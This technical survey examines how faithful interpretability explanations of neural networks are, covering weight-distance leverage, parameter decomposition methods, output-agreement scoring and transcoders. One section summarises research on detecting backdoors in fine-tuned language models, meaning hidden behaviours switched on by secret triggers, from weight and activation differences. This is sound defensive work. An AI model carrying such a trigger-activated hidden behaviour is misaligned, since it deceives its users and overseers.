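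Distance also explains part of the gap in leverage between stages. Shiromani trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with SFT and DPO, and with both, leverage fell as the weights moved further from their starting point. At a relative size of about 0.001, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of SFT. Leverage also depends on the training recipe. Two re-runs of the published OLMo-2-1B recipe ended with leverages of 1,447 and 1,504, close to the original, while a plainer DPO recipe reached 237 to 311 at a similar distance. Most of this difference came from combining a loss that adjusts for answer length with a larger batch size.

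A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, but the released checkpoints cover only later stretches of it, when much of the weight movement may be noise from the random choice of training examples. This may explain the low figure for pretraining. On ordinary prose, stretches of 30,000 to a million steps had leverages of 0.6 to 1.5. Stretches of 814 steps reached 3.9 to 15. The longer stretches sometimes reached 25 on math and code, so the model was probably still learning math and code.

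### Other evidence that size is a poor guide

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether the size of a weight change predicts how much a network forgets. The researchers trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. Three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the digits explained 96%. Some networks forgot a lot after a small weight change, and some large changes caused no forgetting.

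The divergence predicts less well in language models, where it explained 71% of the variation in the same study. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across several models, training methods and datasets, though it estimated the divergence from just 100 examples. A change in outputs on one task therefore predicts changes on others imperfectly, but in the direct comparison it predicted them much better than weight distance did.

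Weight distance can also point to the wrong part of a network. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, compared language models before and after training in reasoning. For each layer, they measured how far the weights had moved and how much the similarity between its activations and those elsewhere in the model had changed. The median correlation between the two measures was −0.014. They then copied a block of layers from each reasoning model into a matching model without that training. In all 18 comparisons, blocks chosen by the change in similarity gave higher math scores than blocks chosen by weight distance.

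The choice of which weights to train can matter more than their number. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 10,000 weights in an adapter, a small set of matrices added to a frozen model. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on a set of grade-school math problems rose from 9.5% to 9.8% when the weights were chosen at random, and to 64.2% when they were chosen for their consistent gradients. The weights chosen by gradient also moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far, so the result doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of distance. In supervised fine-tuning, random choices did almost as well as gradient-based ones on most tasks.

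### What a small leftover could contain

These results suggest that an explanation built from weights can have a very small weight error and still omit everything a training stage taught the model. This is an inference, since Shiromani studied training updates and not explanations. Suppose a set of weight components reproduces the weights of the OLMo-2-1B model after DPO to within 0.085% of their length. The same error could come from scattered noise with almost no effect or from leaving out the entire DPO update, in which case the explanation would describe the model as it was before DPO.

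A large error can also be harmless. Shiromani simplified updates by keeping each entry with a probability of 10%, setting the rest to zero, and multiplying the kept entries by 10. On average, the squared length of the error is nine times that of the update, so the error is about three times as long as the update. For the RLVR update of OLMo-2-1B, the divergence between the simplified and full versions was only 2% of the divergence that the update caused. For the update that turned Qwen2.5-1.5B into a chat model, the figure was 53%.

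One could compute the leverage of the leftover, or remove it and see how the outputs change. Either would be more informative than its length, but both depend on the text used. For example, the RLVR update of Tülu-3 had a leverage of 1,476 on math problems and 112 on Wikipedia text. A leftover that mattered only after a rare phrase could look harmless on any text without that phrase.

### Reading what a weight change contains

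A weight difference contains much more information than its length. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used weight differences to detect backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger in the input switches on. If a layer multiplies its activations a by a matrix W, fine-tuning changes its output by ΔW a, where ΔW is the weight difference. A standard decomposition of ΔW finds the directions in which it changes the output most. Zhong and Raghunathan recorded how closely activations aligned with these directions on ordinary chats, and flagged any input whose alignment fell outside the usual range.

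In nine setups, this method flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to inputs with a trigger and fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Zhong and Raghunathan did not need to know the trigger or have examples of it. However, the method detects a hidden behavior only when someone triggers it, and does not reveal beforehand what the behavior is.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to produce such a description in words. They made thousands of small weight changes, each causing a model to bring up a particular topic after a trigger. They trained an adapter that makes a changed model name its topic when asked, and tested it on 100 unseen changes. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The adapter averaged 4.76, while questioning the changed models without the trigger scored 1.21 to 1.38. The adapter still scored above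 4.5 on kinds of trigger absent from its training. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was useless for summarizing news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa. A fluent answer is therefore not enough reason to trust an adapter on a new kind of change.

Weight changes also leave traces in activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They converted this difference into words and added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the results contained many cooking terms. An AI agent with this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent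 without it did so for 39%, even though it could send the models ten times as many prompts.

Most of these traces seem to come from training on a single narrow subject. They shrank when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, and broad chat training left few or none. The method may therefore miss a behavior learned as a small part of more varied training.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether a language model could detect backdoors without being told the size of the weight change. A script wrote a one-page list of the words that the change affected most, and the language model read it along with a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. It flagged 40 of 47 small models with a backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut deleted the lines that revealed the backdoor, the language model flagged none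 of the 47, so its verdicts depended on the content of the weight change.

The language model did not clearly beat a simple script that read the same page, and it found none of the 48 backdoors in adapters. When it was instead given the differences between the fine-tuned model's outputs and the original's on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut did not test the method against attackers who know about it and try to evade it.

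All four methods compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original ones, and detection ranged from perfect for some models to near chance for others. If an explanation consisted of weights in the same format as the target's, a tester could subtract them from the target's weights and examine the difference in the same way.

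## Explanations built from the network's own weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weight vector θ into components, each a vector the same size as θ. A tester can compare the sum of the components with θ, or run the network with some components removed. The three versions of the method that appeared between January 2025 and April 2026 differ mainly in how they decide which components the network needs for a given input.

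### Attribution-based decomposition

Braun and colleagues start from the idea that a network uses only part of what it has learned on any one input. Suppose it has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but together they form one direction in the space of all weights. Removing that direction from θ should leave the output unchanged on an input unrelated to the sky.

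In the |x| network, the natural components are the two neurons. With the two input weights listed first and the two output weights second, the components are P₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) and P₂ = (0, −1, 0, 1), which add up to θ = (1, −1, 1, 1). The network needs only P₁ at x = 2 and only P₂ at x = −3.

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) looks for such components by training them on three losses. One of these, the faithfulness loss, is the mean squared error between the sum of the components and the target network's weights.

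The minimality loss trains the components so that a few are enough for each input. APD first estimates each component's importance from the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. At x = 2, a small increase in either of the first neuron's weights raises the output by twice that increase, and changes to the second neuron's weights have no effect, so the gradient is (2, 0, 2, 0). APD multiplies this gradient entry by entry with each component and sums the products, which gives an attribution of 4 for P₁ and 0 for P₂. It then runs the network on the sum of the k components with the highest attributions and penalizes any difference from the target's output. With k = 1, it runs P₁ alone, which correctly outputs 2.

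The simplicity loss penalizes components whose weight matrices have a high rank. The simplest matrices have rank one. Such a matrix measures how far its input points in one direction and outputs a multiple of another direction. Without this loss, the whole network could count as a single component.

APD recovered the known mechanisms, with a small error, in three toy networks. In some of these experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the components to reproduce some of the target network's hidden activations, because APD could otherwise find components that added up to the right weights and gave the right outputs, but through different computations.

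### Importance as the opposite of removability

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) identifies three problems with APD. Each component is as large as the whole network, so a hundred components take up a hundred times the memory. APD also requires choosing k in advance, and it finds the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings. Finally, its attributions are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component, because a gradient describes only very small changes.

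Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) solves the memory problem by splitting each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces, or subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Here v is the direction that a subcomponent reads and u is the direction it writes. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but each of its subcomponents takes only 3,840 numbers to store. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because a network can hold more mechanisms than its layers have dimensions. A mechanism that spans several matrices has to be assembled afterwards from its subcomponents.

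SPD also replaces attributions with a definition based on removal. A subcomponent is causally unimportant on an input if one can remove any share of it without changing the output. Small auxiliary networks predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g = 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g = 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.7.

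Training balances two main losses. A reconstruction loss compares the masked network's outputs with the target's, and rises if g is too low for a subcomponent the network needs. An importance loss, the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, pushes every g toward zero. Without it, the auxiliary networks could avoid reconstruction errors by setting every g to 1. SPD also uses APD's faithfulness loss and a loss that applies the masks to one layer at a time. With these losses, SPD recovered the mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones that APD struggled with.

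### What an exact sum guarantees

The components of a parameter-faithful decomposition add up exactly to θ, so running all of them together gives the target's output on every input. But this guarantee covers only the full sum. Someone could choose 99 weight vectors at random and set the hundredth to θ minus their sum. The total would have a weight distance of zero from the target, even though none of the components would be meaningful.

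Requiring a few components to suffice on each input does not solve this problem, as Bushnaq and colleagues show with a lookup table. Each training example gets its own made-up component, which gives the right output on that example and counts as important only there. A leftover component makes the sum exact and never counts as important. This decomposition reproduces the target's output on every training example using only one component at a time. But the components come from the list of inputs and outputs, and have nothing to do with how the network computes the outputs.

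A table with two entries is enough to fool a tester of the |x| network:

- Component A is (4, 0, 0.25, 0). At x = 2 it outputs 0.25 × ReLU(8) = 2, which is right.
- Component B is (−1, 0, 1, 0). At x = −3 it outputs ReLU(3) = 3, which is also right.
- The leftover is (−2, −1, −0.25, 1). The three add up to (1, −1, 1, 1), so the sum is exact.

B is false as an account of the network because it uses the first neuron to handle negative inputs, which the target handles with its second neuron. This causes errors when A and B are added together. Their sum is (3, 0, 1.25, 0), which outputs 1.25 × ReLU(6) = 7.5 at x = 2 and 1.25 × ReLU(−9) = 0 at x = −3, where the correct outputs are 2 and 3.

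| Supposedly unimportant parts that stay in | Output at x = 2, with A kept (target: 2) | Output at x = −3, with B kept (target: 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| The other component | 7.5 | 0 |
| The leftover | 0 | 9.75 |
| Both | 2 | 3 |

The errors appear only when a tester removes some of the unimportant parts and keeps others, not when the tester removes all or none of them. The natural components pass every version of this test. At x = 2, for example, the tester can keep any share of P₂, because its neuron receives a negative number and outputs zero.

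Bushnaq and colleagues call a decomposition mechanistically faithful only if every subset of components that includes all the important ones is sufficient to compute the output. This is much stricter than requiring the important components to be sufficient alone. Suppose two components add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing one shifts the output by 5, so both count as important under the stricter rule.

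The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input. For the first input, the second set only adds unimportant components, which should do no harm. The union should then work for both inputs, and adding more sets could gradually build up an account of the whole network. With the lookup table, the first such union already gives 7.5 and 0.

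Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to GPT-2 small using only two sentences about athletes and their sports. They warn that when a decomposition covers so little of a model, training can accidentally write new computations into the unused components. To counter this, they swapped in the decomposed weights for a random selection of layers at a time, so that these weights always had to work alongside original ones.

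Christensen and Smith also decomposed a toy transformer with two layers. The components' mean squared error against the target's weights was 0.000000003, and the divergence between the outputs was only 0.0001. But the attention pattern in the first layer differed from the target's by a KL divergence of 0.385. Neither the weight error nor the output error showed this difference, though it may be harmless because the task depends on what only one position attends to in that layer.

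### Searching for the worst removal

Random masks would quickly expose the two-entry table, but they can miss problems in a large network. If an error appears only when ten particular parts are each more than 90% present, random masks will trigger it about once in ten billion tries. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, they could find other masks that made the network's predictions worse than random guesses.

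Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) adds a search for masks that produce a large error. An optimizer calculates how the error would change with each r, moves every r in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. It can't change the masks of the important subcomponents, which are fixed at 1. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importance values to reduce the error under the masks the optimizer found.

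VPD also makes the sum exact by definition. For each matrix, it computes the leftover

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ)

and adds it to the list of parts. Unlike a subcomponent, the leftover can have any rank, so it could hide a great deal of computation. VPD prevents this by fixing its importance at zero on every input, which means the search may remove any share of it. The total loss has five terms:

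| Loss | What it penalizes | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the target under the masks that the search finds | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the target under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Importance values above zero | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important very often | 0.0001 |
| Leftover size | The leftover's mean squared weight | 10,000,000 |

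Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency loss because some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs. For a subcomponent whose importance values sum to s over a batch, the loss is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). This expression equals 25.4 for one subcomponent with s = 8, but totals 18.6 for two with s = 4. Separating the jobs therefore lowers the frequency loss, though it does not lower the importance loss.

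*Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the post that announced VPD, reports that the adversarial search seemed important for identifying which parts of a circuit matter. It argues that this casts doubt on circuits found by most other methods, some of which look for the largest set of parts that can be removed without changing the output. The two-entry table illustrates this problem because it passes when all the unimportant parts are removed together.

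### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 weight matrices in the layers of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of the 9,972, or 2.1%, were important at any one token position.

The target's loss on new text from the same source was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents but no leftover, 2.94 with only the important subcomponents at each position, and 2.84 with random masks.

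The target had reached a loss of 2.94 after only 11.8% of its training compute, so the increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the important parts alone predict text about as well as a much less trained model. Even the increase from 2.71 to 2.72 corresponds to losing 18% of the training compute. The leftover's mean squared weight was only 0.0000024, but a small weight difference can still matter, as with the high-leverage updates from fine-tuning.

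Bushnaq and colleagues did not train directly on the important-parts-only score because they found that a decomposition trained on it could score almost perfectly without capturing any more of the target's computation. The score of 2.94 is therefore stronger evidence than it would be if they had trained on it.

The adversarial results are much worse. The KL divergence from the target was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So some ways of removing supposedly unimportant parts leave the model far worse than one that assigns every token equal probability.

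### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues agree that their decomposition is not as robust as they would like, but argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. A network may contain many more mechanisms than it uses on any one input, and the unused ones still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 of them each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a signal at random. Most of the noise cancels, leaving a typical total of about 1. But a search that removes only the negative contributions leaves about 5,000 positive ones, which add up to about 50. Requiring complete robustness would therefore make all 10,000 mechanisms count as important, and the explanation would be nearly as long as the network.

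The argument holds for a search that can tailor its masks to one input, so Bushnaq and colleagues make the search use the same masks for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. In the example, if the noise is independent across 128 texts, each mechanism's average contribution is about 0.01/√128, or 0.0009, in size. Keeping only the mechanisms with a positive average then shifts the signal by about 3.5 per text, instead of 50.

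The divergence of 40.2 comes from a search under this restriction, with a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each, so noise tailored to single inputs is unlikely to explain most of it. The estimate doesn't prove that the decomposition is wrong, because noise in a real network may be correlated between texts, and moderate disturbances can grow as they pass through the layers. But masks that ruin predictions on a whole batch look more like the systematic defects that Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find. They also suspect that a decomposition could be substantially more robust than this one.

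They suggest a practical standard instead, in which a decomposition should withstand the removals that someone might realistically make, on the inputs that person cares about. A 320-step search for the worst case is not a realistic edit, and random removals raised the loss only to 2.84. However, people who edit a model choose which parts to remove deliberately. They might remove everything related to biology, for example, and nobody has shown whether the effects of such choices are closer to the random case or to the worst one.

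The edits that Bushnaq and colleagues tried worked as intended. Removing two subcomponents that seemed to close angle brackets cut the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.046 on a prompt that called for one. They also changed what a single subcomponent writes, so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. They had picked emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal with nothing else. An adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. These are useful demonstrations, but two chosen cases are weak evidence about the thousands of other subcomponents.

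### Comparison with transcoders

VPD initially seemed clearly better than transcoders because it raised the model's loss less for any given number of active parts. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train to reproduce each layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained transcoders on the final output too, and tested them in three ways. In the clean-input test, every transcoder receives the original model's activations. In the error-propagating test, each receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The third test replaces one layer at a time.

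VPD had no advantage over transcoders that were tested under the conditions they were trained for. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 with clean inputs and by 0.32 with propagating errors, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 across all three tests. But when the tests were switched, transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5, and those trained with propagating errors raised it by 1.6 to 2.2. They had learned to compensate for one pattern of errors instead of copying what each layer does.

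VPD's stability is a real advantage, but the comparison somewhat favors VPD. Its training masks random selections of matrices, so it resembles all three tests, while each transcoder was trained for only one. Training a transcoder on a mixture of the three would show how much of the stability comes from using the target's own weights rather than from varied training.

VPD also avoided a common problem with transcoders, which tend to split general features into narrower ones when given more capacity. With capacities from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents (by a stricter count than the one above), while transcoders used nearly all of their capacity. VPD's stable count is good evidence against a hidden lookup table, which would grow to use the added capacity.

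A second test of splitting is less convincing. Bushnaq and colleagues matched parts between a small and a large decomposition by the directions they write. In the smaller transcoder, 57% of features had several matches in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents for VPD. But VPD's subcomponents differ so much between decompositions that few are likely to match.

The same weakness appears when VPD runs twice from different random starting points. The average similarity between the best-matching directions was about 0.5, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28. Transcoders trained layer by layer scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network might have many equally faithful decompositions. Still, two parameter-faithful decompositions of one network can contain quite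 different parts, so a claim about a particular subcomponent needs more support than the fact that the subcomponents add up exactly to the network's weights.

### An outside test on larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (September 2026) tested VPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They showed a language model four texts on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. For VPD's components, the success rates were 37%, 20% and 22% respectively, compared with 20% for guessing.

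They also removed the components that most affected a chosen feature in the matrix's output and measured how well the effect stayed confined to that feature. Removing VPD's components was 0.5 to 0.9 times as precise as removing random ones.

Cao and colleagues' own method scored 57% to 68% on the first test and was 2.7 to 6.7 times as precise as random removal on the second. It trains rank-one components to reproduce the matrix's output on real activations, and uses a feature of those activations to switch each component on. It does not require the components to add up to the matrix or to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that these requirements had mixed effects on VPD and generally harmed transcoders.

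Cao and colleagues' results seriously challenge the claim that VPD is ready for larger models. The comparison may understate what VPD can do, because they used the same VPD loss coefficients for all three models. Bushnaq and colleagues advise tuning the importance coefficient for each model, though Cao and colleagues tried adjusting it automatically and report that their conclusions held. Both tests measure how readable and separable the components are, but a readable component can still misdescribe the computation. Cao and colleagues also drop the exact sum, so they lose the guarantee that all the parts together behave like the target on unfamiliar inputs.

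### Decomposing only part of a network

Decomposing a frontier model with VPD would take several orders of magnitude more compute than decomposing the four-layer model did. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) proposes explaining only what a network does on chosen inputs. The method trains on separate streams of target data and ordinary text. On the target data, a few subcomponents must reproduce the network's output while a search tries to disrupt it by removing shares of everything else, including the leftover. On ordinary text, the leftover is always kept in full.

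In targeted decomposition, the leftover holds every mechanism that the target data does not use, whereas in VPD it is a small error that training pushes toward zero. The components and the leftover still sum exactly to the network's weights, so the decomposition is still parameter-faithful, but most of the network may be in the leftover, which nobody has tried to explain.

In one experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted CSS, the language for styling web pages, in the same four-layer model. They found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the compute needed for the full decomposition. A model made only of these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried.

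They then targeted two lines of Python code in a 12-layer model, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one line erased its completion with almost no effect on other text. When they ran the method without the stream of ordinary text, the resulting decomposition still reproduced both completions, so agreement on the target data could not distinguish it from the first. However, removing any of its subcomponents had heavy side effects elsewhere.

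Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped what two pairs of subcomponents write. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", as it should if the subcomponents link each library to its abbreviation. Its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is stronger evidence than a successful removal, because the decomposition was not trained for swaps. They chose the two pairs in advance and tried no others. However, the task is easy, because the model only has to recall two short memorized phrases.

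The subcomponents also depend on the target data. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 77 subcomponents when they targeted the same two lines in the four-layer model, but those lines use at least 1,708 in the full decomposition of that model. One reason is that two mechanisms can merge into one subcomponent if they always act together on the target data, even if other text would separate them.

### Mechanisms that removal cannot find

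Both full and targeted decompositions can miss a backup mechanism. Suppose two mechanisms each send a signal of 1 and the network outputs their sum, capped at 1, so that either mechanism alone is enough to produce an output of 1. A decomposition can label the first mechanism important and the second unimportant. As long as the first stays in, removing any share of the second doesn't change the output, so the decomposition passes every test that VPD applies. But deleting the first mechanism won't stop the behavior, because the second still produces an output of 1.

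Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed the problem in a toy transformer that they had trained to copy a number in two separate attention layers, either of which was enough. Their decomposition put many of the attention subcomponents in the leftover. To detect such cases, they tried removing a subcomponent once from the full network and once from the circuit of important parts alone. If the removal does little harm in the full network but much more in the circuit, something outside the circuit is probably compensating for the loss. With this check, they found no hidden backups for the two Python lines in the 12-layer model, but they found signs of some in the CSS decomposition. The check works only when the backup compensates almost completely, and they could use it to assess only a small fraction of the subcomponents.

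Mechanisms that are always active pose a different problem. A respondent in the discussion of *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that VPD would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position of every text. VPD distinguishes mechanisms by the inputs on which they are unimportant, and there would be no such inputs for these circuits.

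## Agreement on inputs like the training data

A tester can compare outputs by running the network and its explanation on the same inputs, chosen to resemble the training data. This doesn't require access to the network's weights, as removing a component does. The result depends partly on the choice of score, because the usual scores can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

### Four ways to score a match

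Suppose a language model gives "tea" a probability of 0.50, "coffee" 0.45 and "milk" 0.05, and the text continues with "tea". Explanation A gives the three words 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Explanation B gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

The simplest score is whether the explanation and the network put the same word first. The KL divergence compares all the probabilities, and so does the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Another common score uses the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the word that actually came next:

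share of loss recovered = (baseline's loss − explanation's loss) / (baseline's loss − network's loss)

In this example, the baseline gives all three words the same probability.

| Score | Explanation A | Explanation B | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top word | no | yes | yes |
| KL divergence | 0.005 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Share of loss recovered | 74% | 245% | 100% |

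Explanation A barely changes the probabilities, but the top two words were so close that they swap places. Explanation B gets the top word right but gives it far too high a probability. It recovers more than 100% of the loss because it happens to predict this word better than the network does. Over many texts, such gains can cancel out worse predictions elsewhere, so recovering 100% of the loss does not mean that the outputs match. Accuracy has the same weakness, because it stays the same if a compressed copy of a model answers 1,000 questions and loses 50 right answers but gains 50 others. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) therefore recommends counting the answers that flip between right and wrong, which in this example is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

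A weak baseline also inflates the share of loss recovered. The important parts of the VPD decomposition recovered 97% of the loss relative to a model that gives every token the same probability, but they predicted text only about as well as a much less trained version of the target model.

Averaging the KL divergence across tokens also hides differences between models. A small disturbance of size ε changes the top token at a rate proportional to ε, but the KL divergence grows as ε². Estimating the rate from the divergence therefore requires taking the square root at each token before averaging, but most reports give only the average divergence. Suppose one model has a divergence of 0.01 at every token, and another has a divergence of 1 at one token in a hundred and 0 at the rest. Both average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

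*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* tested how well KL divergence and total variation track changes in a model's top token, using 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of tokens whose top choice changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. In 11% of pairs of compression results from different models and texts, KL divergence was lower for the copy that changed more top tokens. The same was true of total variation in 1% of pairs.

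### What a clean sample guarantees

Suppose an explanation gives the same top answer as the network on all 10,000 test inputs. If the true share of disagreements is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the explanation and the network agree on all 10,000 sampled inputs, the tester can rule out a disagreement rate above 0.03% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no disagreements less than 5% of the time. But a rate of 0.03% still allows 300,000 disagreements in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion inputs with no disagreements.

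The inputs must also be independent, and neighboring tokens are not independent. If the 10,000 inputs are tokens from only 20 documents, the tester may have learned little more than that those 20 documents contained no disagreement. The bound is then that at most 14% of documents contain a disagreement.

Choosing the explanation after seeing the results weakens the bound further. If the tester tries k explanations and keeps one that passes, the bound becomes roughly (3 + ln k)/n, or 0.06% for 20 explanations and 10,000 inputs. Training an explanation on the test inputs amounts to choosing among a huge number of candidates, which makes the bound useless, so the tester then needs inputs that weren't used in training.

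Even a large, fresh and independent sample supports a bound only for inputs drawn in the same way. The pruned |x| network would pass a test on ten million numbers between 0 and 4 but fail on every negative number. Similarly, an explanation might go wrong only after a phrase that appears in one input in a million. A sample of 10,000 inputs has a 1% chance of including the phrase, but someone who knows the phrase can put it in every input.

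### A transcoder that memorizes a data point

Transcoders show how an explanation can learn to agree with a network for the wrong reasons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used them to replace a transformer's layers of ordinary neurons with wider layers of features. Feature i reads one direction eᵢ of the layer's input x and writes another direction dᵢ to the output:

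aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x − bᵢ)

ŷ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ and the layer's true output y, plus a sparsity penalty that grows with the number and size of the active features. Neither term depends on how the layer computes y.

Olah's toy model shows that a transcoder can use a different mechanism from the network's even when it only has to reproduce the effect of a single layer. Olah also gives a reason to expect the mechanisms to match, which is that few other methods could reproduce the network's state after just one layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to match in memory after every step would probably be the same program.

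The target network in this model applies the two-neuron |x| network to each entry in a list of numbers. In the training data, each entry is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Trained on these data, the transcoder learns almost exactly the network's own neurons.

Olah then replaces 5% of the inputs with copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The network treats p like any other input and handles its first three entries separately. But the transcoder now learns an additional feature that recognizes p as a whole and outputs p:

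p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

For example, p · p = 3, so with λ = 1 and b = 2 the feature outputs 1 × p on the repeated point. On an input with a single 1 it outputs zero, because 1 − 2 is negative. The transcoder's features for the first three entries also rotate so that they are inactive at p. The first one might become ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), which is zero at p but still correct when x₁ is positive and the other two entries are zero.

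The sparsity penalty causes this because the network's own method needs three active features for p, while memorizing p needs only one. Olah varied the strength of the penalty and the share of repeated points, and found that their product determined whether memorizing features formed.

The loss in accuracy can be small. With the weights above, the input (1, 1, 0) gives (0.4, 0.4, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). But if each entry is nonzero only 2% of the time, just 0.1% of inputs have two or more nonzero entries among the first three and are not p. A test on a few hundred inputs could easily miss the problem.

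To detect memorization, Olah scores each feature by its contribution at p. The score is the length of the contribution along the direction of p minus the largest of the contribution's first three entries, or zero if the difference is negative. A feature that contributes (1, 1, 1) scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73, while one that contributes (1, 0, 0) scores zero because 0.58 − 1 is negative. The score works only because Olah knew which point to look for.

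### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The memorizing feature gives the right output at p but responds wrongly to small changes in the input. If the third entry of p drops to 0.9, the network returns (1, 1, 0.9). With the example weights, the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because its single feature lowers all three outputs together.

The Jacobian describes these responses. It is a table of slopes whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For the first three entries at p, the two Jacobians are

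network: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

transcoder: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the sum of the squared differences between the two tables to the training loss. Here the sum is 6, because the six off-diagonal entries each differ by 1. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would take a great deal of computation, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results. If each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, the three outputs differ by v₂ + v₃, v₁ + v₃ and v₁ + v₂, and the squares of these differences also add up to 6 on average.

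In a ReLU layer, each active neuron adds its output weights times its input weights to the Jacobian. Reordering or rescaling the neurons doesn't change this sum, so matching Jacobians compares the two layers' weights without the problems these symmetries cause for weight distance. In the toy model, matching Jacobians removed the memorizing feature, but the features for the first three entries stayed slightly rotated.

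Olah calls these results preliminary and describes two limits. One is that a transcoder can get around the sparsity penalty by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the penalty, but they change the slopes a great deal. A penalty that levels off for large activations, and so comes closer to counting active features, helps with this.

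The second limit is that a perfect match may be undesirable. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, an arrangement called superposition. If an active feature uses ten neurons, the Jacobian contains one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones for other features the same neurons help represent. Olah considers the weak directions a side effect that an explanation should leave out.

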